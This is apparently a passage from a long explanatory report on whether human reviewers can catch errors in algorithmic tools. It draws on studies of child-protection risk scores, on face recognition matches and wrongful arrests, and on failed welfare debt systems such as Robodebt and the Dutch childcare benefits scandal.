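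Random assignment makes it possible to test this, because the children in the two groups faced the same dangers on average before any decision. If the children whom teams chose not to investigate later did better in the group with scores, the teams must have become better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

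Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When teams had the score, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were almost entirely in difficult cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been to hospital. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a long and disorganised history, which left the team more time to consider what had changed.

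This would also explain why high scores did not lead to more visits. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have achieved little. A team deciding where a visit would help has to judge something the score does not measure.

It is also possible that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, teams tried to look up the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable. These children did about as well as those in the group without scores, so opening the tool was probably not enough. The trial did not test whether a wrong score would have worked as well as a right one.

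That limits what we can learn from the trial about claim (b). The tool gave teams no recommendation to override, and nobody counted how many wrong scores the teams noticed. The trial is better evidence that a tool can improve supervisors' judgement than that they can correct its errors.

### Could the score have done better alone?

State law would not have allowed a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they may not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated an algorithm that selected the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation.

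The researchers used the children whose teams had no score. Where the algorithm would have made the same decision as the team, hospital records showed the result. If the team investigated a child whom the algorithm would have left alone, the researchers assumed that the child would have done just as well without the visit. If the algorithm would have investigated a child whom the team left alone, they tried a range of values for how much the visit would have helped. These assumptions favour the algorithm and guarantee that it does at least as well as teams without the score.

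Even so, children did slightly better in the real group, where teams had the score, as long as the assumed benefit of a visit was realistic. The difference could be due to chance, so the simulation shows only that the algorithm alone had no clear advantage, even under generous assumptions. It does not establish that teams with the score protect children better than the algorithm alone.

The simulation's results are clearer on which children would have been investigated. The algorithm would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these extra visits would have reduced harm further. Teams with the score did not increase investigations of these groups in the same way.

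The score may also have corrected a racial bias in the teams' decisions. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a child who was not Black. With the tool, the rates were similar. But only 170 Black children took part, about 4% of the sample, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children. Grimon and Mills also found that a software error had made an earlier result on health disparities look highly statistically significant. The corrected estimates still suggest that these disparities narrowed, but the changes could be due to chance.

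### Scores in the morning only

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in another large western county. Teams there discussed up to four reports in an hour. Because of a technical limitation, they could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, so the researchers could compare the two. The study had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report, but its main calculations used only 6,845.

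The effects were small and faded over time. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, teams that used the tool were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate families in the second-lowest of five risk categories, but no more likely to investigate those in the high-risk categories. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool moved cases towards a less intrusive kind of inquiry. But in their fullest model, families in the lowest-risk category became about 6 percentage points more likely to face a formal investigation.

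The study's design is much weaker than a randomised trial. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. The two sessions also received different kinds of report. Researchers would usually check how much mornings and afternoons already differed before the tool was introduced. The abstract describes such a comparison, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible. The study therefore cannot refute the Colorado results, but it is a reason not to assume that other counties would see the same results.

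The fading of the benefit is harder to dismiss, because teams consulted the tool more often over time. They may have already learned what they could from it, or they may have looked at the score and disregarded it. The score may also have become less accurate. In Colorado, the benefit was similar for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial and absent for those who entered in the last quarter. Grimon and Mills attribute the missing benefit to the short time they had left to observe the last group's hospital visits.

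Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals better than the workers' decisions did. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring families by default and require teams to explain any override. Grimon and Mills found little to gain from such a rule. In Colorado, uninvestigated children with a score of 20 had far more harm-related hospital visits than average when teams did not have the score, but only slightly more when they did. Both findings can hold because workers deciding whether to investigate are not trying to predict whether a child will be removed.

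### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania provided a more direct test of whether workers can correct a score. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. At that time, the tool predicted both removal and another call to the hotline, and showed the higher of the two scores. If the removal score was 18 or more, the call worker needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate.

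The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some of its inputs wrongly. Some database searches returned zero when they should have found something in a person's history. Most of the scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done, up to December 2017.

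Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Families whose correct score was in the mandatory range were about equally likely to be investigated, however low the displayed score was.

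The workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. Below the top range, a score that was too high made little difference to how often they investigated. When the tool wrongly flagged an investigation as mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all mandatory flags. So they rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, but also about a third of all mandatory flags. On these figures, the odds of a mandatory flag being right were at least 16% higher if the workers accepted it than they were before review. The invented reviewer of benefit claims described earlier doubled the odds. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged some workers from rejecting a flag.

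In Allegheny County, human review worked best at finding endangered children the tool had missed, and did less to protect families the tool had wrongly marked as dangerous.

In this study, a "wrong" score mostly means one that differed from the tool's own corrected score. Workers could see the records from which the tool should have calculated that score, so they had a good chance of noticing the error. They might not notice if the model used all the correct data and still produced a poor estimate of the family's risk. The study shows that people can guard against faulty software, which is valuable because nobody had planned for this fault. It is much weaker evidence that they can correct the model itself.

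### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Later research examined whether the workers also corrected racial bias in the tool. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculated what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the tool had decided alone. Among children whose cases allowed a choice, the tool would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation. Workers with the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, so the gap was 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9.

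That comparison is less favourable to the workers than it looks. Following the simulated tool would have meant investigating more children overall (58% of them), which may explain some of the larger gap. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by holding the number of investigations constant.

The researchers' finding about accuracy reversed when the county sent them better data. In their first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time, and workers who used it were right 46.5% of the time. With the better data, the workers were right 50.4% of the time and the tool 48.4%. The gap between Black and white children hardly changed, but Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show whether the tool or the workers were more accurate.

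Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They examined 79,725 reports, mainly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. After it was introduced, that gap fell by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months also shrank, by about half in the researchers' preferred estimate, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

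Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's disparity, while Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced the disparity in workers' decisions. Both can be right, because the disparity when workers used the tool was smaller than in a simulation of the tool alone and smaller than before workers had the tool.

But the improvement was greatest where workers had the least freedom. Among reports scored 18 to 20, most of which the county investigated by default, the racial gap fell by 65% and stayed down. Across all reports, it fell sharply at first and then rebounded. The default may have restrained workers whose decisions differed most by race. Part of the change also seems to have come from investigating more high-risk white families, so the smaller gap did not necessarily mean fewer investigations of Black families.

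Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for signs that decisions had improved. In some cases, workers dismissed a report and the authorities removed the child within six months. The share of such reports fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These are comparisons with earlier years, so other changes in the county may have contributed to the declines. They also rely on the agency's own findings about which families were dangerous.

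### What the workers knew

The bail judges described earlier mostly overruled a score after reading much the same facts that it contained. Child protection workers had two kinds of information that could reveal a misleading score: the current allegation, which the score left out, and the original records. A family with no history gets a low score even if a teacher has just reported burns on the child's arm. The worker can see that the score leaves out this report without understanding the algorithm.

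Colorado's score was deliberately narrow in scope. Workers knew it summarised only the past, and managers trained them with examples of when it would mislead them. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour was important, and suggest that giving an algorithm more data may not always help the people who use it. In Allegheny County, the workers had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether staff who had always worked with a score would be as good at noticing a wrong one.

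Deciding in a group may also have helped. One worker can remember the family while another checks the records, and the team has to persuade a doubtful member before it can agree. But teams in the Colorado trial met whether or not they had the score, so the trial did not compare groups with individuals. Larger teams seemed to gain more in fairness, although the trial did not randomly assign workers to teams. Groups are not essential for catching errors, since Allegheny's workers noticed many wrong scores without meeting in teams.

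### Poor families and foster care

Critics object to the data these tools use as well as their accuracy. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research arguing that child protection already watches some families too closely and makes arbitrary decisions about them, and that these patterns enter Allegheny County's tool through the records it uses. The tool draws on contact with public welfare, mental health services, the courts and the jail. A mother treated at a public clinic may therefore have a record that a richer mother with a private therapist lacks. If the tool treats such records as signs of danger, seeking government help can make a family look more suspect.

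The critics also object that removal from home is a poor measure of harm. The authorities decide which children to remove, so a score that predicts removal is open to the label bias described earlier. It may rate poor children as being at higher risk partly because investigators remove them more readily.

Supporters of risk scores can partly answer their critics with evidence from Colorado, where children with higher scores also had more hospital visits for harm. This held across races and income groups, so the score measures more than the agency's habits. Investigators there did not see the score, so a high one could not directly persuade them to remove a child. But a score can correlate with real danger and still exaggerate the danger in poor families. It can also affect removals indirectly, by changing which families an investigator visits.

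Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a study by Parker and colleagues (2022), which found that such tools led to more investigation of poor families in some counties of a state and smaller disparities in others. Eiermann (2024) examined 121 counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, though racial gaps narrowed and interventions in poor families may have increased. In both studies, agencies used the tools after deciding to investigate, so neither study tested the decision that workers made in Colorado or Allegheny County. Oregon stopped using its tool after people raised concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped its plans partly for the same reason.

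Allegheny County did more than most agencies to examine its tool. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county commissioned an ethical analysis before introducing the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. Some families and workers have told researchers they see considerable benefits in certain uses of such tools. Others had little idea how Allegheny's tool worked. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, call workers there thought the tool was unreliable and made a game of guessing what produced its scores.

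The hospital measures in the Colorado trial would not detect a parent's distress at an unnecessary visit or a family's later reluctance to ask for help. The number of investigations stayed the same, so the tool probably did not increase these harms overall, but it may have changed which families experienced them.

Several of the researchers also have ties to the tools. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the morning and afternoon study and the study of racial gaps, led the development of the Colorado tool. She and Emily Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they built Allegheny's tool under contract, still work with the county and have interests in a data consultancy. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but Vaithianathan's research centre supplied the scores and ran the randomisation, and their trial is part of a wider programme led by her and Putnam-Hornstein. A coding error at the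 centre disrupted part of the randomisation, so Grimon and Mills excluded the affected children or adjusted for the problem. Chouldechova, who co-wrote the study of wrong scores, had earlier published with both Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. Such ties may give researchers better access to data and a stronger interest in favourable results, though Vaithianathan also co-wrote the study that found small effects that faded.

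## Does a human check make face recognition matches safe to act on?

Child protection workers could correct some wrong scores because they had information the scores left out. A police officer reviewing a face recognition match may have only the two photographs the software has already compared. Many forces therefore tell officers to treat a match as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone.

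### How a search finds lookalikes

Face recognition software locates the face in a photograph and converts it into a list of numbers called a *template*. It then compares two templates and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. The threshold depends on how many false positives the user will accept (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*). The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software reports as a match. A higher threshold lowers this rate, but the software then misses more genuine matches.

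A passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph. A police search compares one image, perhaps from a security camera, with a whole database, so there are many more chances for error:

*expected wrong candidates = photographs searched × false match rate*

With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of 1,000,000 photographs returns about 100 wrong candidates. The culprit is one of roughly 101 candidates if he is in the database, and otherwise all the candidates are innocent.

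Modern software can do much better. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, report that on good photographs it can miss fewer than 1% of genuine matches with a false match rate below one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, the same search would return about one wrong candidate. But Britain's Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, Parliament's science research office, so a search there could still return about 16 wrong candidates. These estimates are rough because the false match rate varies with image quality and between demographic groups.

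A similarity score is also easy to misread, because a score of 99% does not mean a 99% chance that the photographs show the same person. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a former security guard at a Nevada casino swore that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing alike.

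### Comparing strangers

People are good at recognising faces they know and much worse at comparing the faces of strangers. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs when comparing photographs with the people in front of them.

Matching faces is harder when software has picked the candidates for their similarity. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this with real passport applications. For each applicant, software searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. Half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to choose the applicant or answer "absent". Passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right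 48% of the time, the same as untrained people, and their length of service made no difference. Someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 50%, but would never have found a match. Seven specialist examiners scored 69%.

Better software has not made the reviewer's job easier. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of high-quality photographs that four commercial systems had scored. The researchers chose the most similar pairs in each range of scores and did not tell the volunteers what the software had decided. Volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 8.5% of the time when the pair was similar enough to pass only a loose threshold, and 21% of the time when it would pass a much stricter one. They recognised only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person.

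A strict threshold is still safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and if reviewers accept 8.5% of them, 85 remain. A rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten, and if reviewers accept 21% of them, about two remain. But the people in those two matches look very much alike, so a second reviewer might well accept them too. This limits how much the EU's rule that two people must confirm some matches protects people.

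If volunteers accept 67% of genuine pairs and 21% of false ones, their acceptance roughly triples the odds that a match is right. If a search of the national database returns one genuine candidate and 16 wrong ones, the volunteers would still accept about five wrong candidates for each right one. Trained examiners would probably do better, while blurred images from security cameras would make the task harder.

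### Seeing the machine's answer

In practice, reviewers usually know the software has proposed a match. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how this affects people's judgement. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for between two and ten seconds. Each participant gave an answer, saw a simulated system's answer and then gave a final answer. Participants knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

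Seeing the system's answer raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have done better by accepting every answer, because their final error rate was nearly three times the system's. They rejected many of its correct answers, and gave up some of their own correct answers when it was wrong. On the pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% once they saw its answer, depending on how long they had viewed the faces. These percentages are imprecise because the system made only six errors in the whole test. A police reviewer could also normally look at the photographs again before giving a final answer, which participants could not do.

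People may defer to any earlier opinion, not only a computer's. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes an experiment in which 376 volunteers judged how similar two faces were. A label showing an earlier decision changed their judgments, and the effect was the same whether they thought the decision came from a computer or a person. An investigator who receives a possible match from a colleague may therefore be influenced by both the software and the colleague.

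Combining a person's judgment with the software's can improve accuracy if the person judges the faces separately. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged the software's ratings with those of each of 73 people, including professional examiners and students. The average was more accurate than either alone when the person and the software were about equally good. People who were moderately less accurate than the software also helped. For example, someone who rated a genuine pair above a false one 86% of the time could improve the results of a system that did so 95% of the time. Including people who were much worse than the software usually made the results less accurate than the software's alone.

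This arrangement differs from supervision because the person never decides whether to overrule the software. It works because people and software make different mistakes. People can also notice scars or tattoos, which the software may ignore.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The arrest of Robert Williams led Detroit's police chief to complain of "sloppy" work. In January 2020, police arrested Williams at home in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search using a security camera image had returned his old driving licence photograph, and a state police examiner had passed it on with a warning that it was only a lead. Detectives then asked a security contractor to pick the thief from a set of photographs. She chose Williams, but she had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video.

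Her choice added almost no evidence, though it looked like corroboration. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing him with the video was likely to notice the resemblance too. Detectives did not check where he had been at the time. In 2024 Detroit settled his lawsuit and agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

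A police officer in Reno arrested Jason Killinger on the basis of a face recognition match, despite seeing evidence against it. The Peppermill Casino's system had identified Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger gave the officer a driving licence in his own name. It was a Real ID, which requires proof of identity, but the officer suggested that someone at the state's licensing department might have helped him get a false one. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Biometric Update reports that, according to court records, her department ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

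Killinger has settled with the casino and is suing the city, which he says trained its officers inadequately. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of its alerts were false, while the former guard put the figure closer to 50%. Even if only 10% were false, a valid licence should have been more convincing than an alert.

Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that an officer ignored a department rule on face recognition matches. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. He says in his complaint that department policy allowed officers to use a match as a lead but not to establish identity. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition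 Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not settle whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

The case of Angela Lipps is the most informative because two police departments reviewed the same match. In spring 2025, a woman with fake identity cards stole from banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, North Dakota. A search with Clearview AI, a commercial service, linked the photograph on one card to Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Her lawsuit says West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while a Fargo detective used it to get a warrant. US marshals arrested her in July, and she spent more than five months in custody.

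Lipps had a neck tattoo that the woman in the security footage lacked. Her bank records, which eventually cleared her, showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint says that West Fargo and state policies both barred officers from relying on a match alone. It does not identify a rule of Fargo's own.

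According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), Fargo's police chief at the time admitted that his officers wrongly thought the software had compared Lipps with the footage, when it had compared her only with the photograph on the card. He added that a person's picture on a fake card does not show that the person used it. Even a correct match would therefore have been weak evidence, and a reviewer who carefully compared the two photographs could have confirmed it and still sent the wrong woman to jail.

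Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police technology, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Some of the most recent claims are still before the courts, such as Robert Dillon's in Florida, described in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of the technology, according to a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union. These cases show how human review fails, but its failure rate is unknown because nobody has counted how many matches led police to the right person, or how many wrong ones officers rejected as West Fargo's did.

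### Cameras on London's streets

Metropolitan Police officers often accepted false matches in early trials of live face recognition in London. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and reported in 2019 that the system had produced 42 matches they could assess. Officers judged 26 of them credible, but identity checks confirmed only eight. Four people disappeared into the crowd before anyone could check, so the number of correct matches may have been slightly higher.

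The force's recent figures are far better. It scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were wrong. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none, according to the force's account in Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Most of the improvement since 2019 must come from better software, settings or watchlists, because an alert counts as false whether or not an officer catches the mistake. The human check also worked. An officer who stops someone in the street can ask who they are, and a mistaken stop takes a few minutes.

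These are the force's own figures. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts concerned black people, which the force called statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. Even if half the people scanned had been black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 18. To support its claim, the force would need to show who walked past its cameras and who was on its watchlists.

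Two later pilots show why the base rate matters. In Croydon, south London, about 470,000 people passed fixed cameras, and the police made 173 arrests and reported one false alert. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned 330,000 faces at railway stations and had one false alert and no correct ones. The two systems raised false alerts at similar rates, but nearly every alert in Croydon was correct, while the only alert at the stations was wrong.

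Police say the technology helps them catch dangerous people. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests covered in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) involved violence against women and girls. By November 2026 the force had linked more than 3,000 arrests since 2024 to live face recognition, and more than 2,000 of the people arrested had appeared in court. Officers might have found some of them anyway, but arresting a person wanted for rape after they walk past a camera is still a success, and the human check takes little effort.

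### Searches after a crime

British police make far more use of retrospective searches, which compare an image from an investigation with stored custody photographs. They request more than 300,000 of these searches a year. An operator checks the results and sends possible matches to an investigator, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on face recognition. In a related Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third either wrongly believed that a match meets the legal standard for evidence of identity or were unsure. *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, published by Biometric Update, explains that a match does not meet that standard. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the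 case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours.

Supervision of these reviewers was also patchy. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

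In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate HMICFRS calls face recognition searches a valuable tool that can quickly identify suspects and missing or dead people. However, forces could not clearly show that the searches had improved their results.

The police have also had trouble choosing a match threshold. After tests in 2024 showed that the national database's software produced more false matches for some demographic groups, they made the threshold stricter. This reduced both false and successful matches, and they loosened it again within the month after officers complained. The looser setting left more false matches for human reviewers to catch, and many reviewers did not know the rules. The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

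### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases and can return a name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status. SAN's *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images* takes the 200 million figure from the app's user manuals. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many images would produce about 200 lookalikes, and the software would have to pick out the right person from among them.

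Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told its members that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status. According to Common Dreams, he added that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app identifies the person as an alien. This is his account of what officials said, so it does not establish what ICE's written instructions to agents are.

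The most recent known policy of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, bars officers from using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, according to a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group. Setting aside a birth certificate because of a match would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Thompson has introduced a bill on the app. A fact sheet from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, describes the app as unproven.

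When agents used the app on a woman detained in Oregon, it returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* draws on testimony from an official of the border agency, which also uses the app. The agents could tell that something was wrong because the names conflicted, but a single wrong name would have looked like any other result.

London's police began testing a similar phone app in November 2026, with stricter rules. Officers may not photograph people at random. They must first try other reasonable ways of identifying someone, and a trained officer must consider any match alongside other available information, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. On the first day, police used the app to identify an intoxicated woman who had walked into traffic, and arranged medical help for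 her.

The order of the checks matters because recognising a face does not establish citizenship. Mobile Fortify could identify a person correctly but retrieve a record from before she became a citizen, the same kind of outdated record that led Texas to flag some voters. An agent who compared her face with the stored photograph would not notice the error. Her naturalisation certificate would reveal it, but only if the agent trusted the certificate over the app.

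## How did review fail in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan?

People wrongly flagged by a tool often have evidence that would clear them, such as a payslip or a birth certificate. In the 2010s, welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan left them to produce that evidence themselves, and imposed debts or penalties on many who did not. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed money back from people who had received benefits. The Dutch tax authority demanded repayment of childcare benefit from parents it suspected of fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect and punish fraud.

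| | Australia, 2015–2019 | Netherlands, from 2013 | Michigan, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials took the data to show | The person earned more than she reported | The application resembled earlier incorrect ones | The claimant lied about work or wages |
| Where the official stood | The process set a debt if the person did not explain the difference | Officials checked the highest-scoring applications | Officials took no part in most cases, and otherwise applied the computer's rules |
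| What the official could see | An income total, without the amount for each fortnight | The application, but not the reasons for its score | The discrepancy and any answers from the claimant |
| Who had to prove what | The person had to show what she had earned, sometimes years earlier | Parents had to prove their entitlement, often without learning what was missing | The claimant had to answer a questionnaire within 10 or 14 days |
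| How the errors came to light | Tribunal rulings, a class action and a royal commission | An ombudsman, whistle-blowers, journalists and a parliamentary inquiry | A claimants' advocate, a state audit and a lawsuit |

### Robodebt and income averaging

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Department of Human Services spread the recorded income evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. This is called *income averaging*.

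Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, truthfully reports this, and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under the invented rules of this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight. Her tax record correctly shows $26,000 for the year, which averaging turns into $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. On that income, her benefit should have been only $200:

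*apparent debt = 13 fortnights × ($600 − $200) = $5,200*

She was entitled to every payment, so she owes nothing. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If a man claims the same benefit all year and conceals $2,000 he earned in one fortnight, averaging gives him earnings of about $77 a fortnight, too little to affect his benefit, even though he was overpaid $600.

Averaging works for people with steady earnings. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, explained on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Students are especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A gap between the tax record and the income someone had reported was therefore a good reason to ask them about it, but not a sound basis for calculating a debt.

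The department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy and relied on them to check it. If they didn't explain it, the department charged them a debt based on their averaged income, and no official first had to find out when they had earned the money. The government then took repayments from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Between 2015 and 2019 it unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million.

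Officials had known about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to the royal commission's account quoted by the Federal Court of Australia. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document that said the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the draft cabinet proposal said none was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

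The tribunal that heard appeals against officials' decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Its members looked at individual cases and recognised the error, as claim (b) expects a supervisor to do. But the government continued to use averaging on everyone else, including the many who never appealed. The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month a group of recipients began a class action.

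The royal commission published its report in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the report's finding that the scheme had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

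Recipients also reopened the class action, which the government had settled in 2021 for about $112 million, because of documents that the commission made public. They now alleged that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement, so no court tried that allegation. In June 2026, a judge approved up to $475 million in further compensation. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and the programme cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total.

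Many people covered by the settlement can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or apply for an individual assessment, which may take until July 2028. Relatives who suffered psychiatric illness after a death linked to a Robodebt can also claim. The settlement has a separate category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had taken. So some of the people flagged by income averaging had been overpaid, although averaging could not show by how much.

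### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority works out the final amount later. This makes fraud easier and can leave honest families with large repayments. In 2013, a criminal gang was found to have registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Political pressure to fight fraud had been growing since 2011, and it then increased further.

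That year the tax authority introduced a risk model. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says staff trained the model on correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application or change with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare provider, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. In principle, officials checked every application that scored above 0.8, along with the highest-scoring of the rest. The head of the benefits office said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments.

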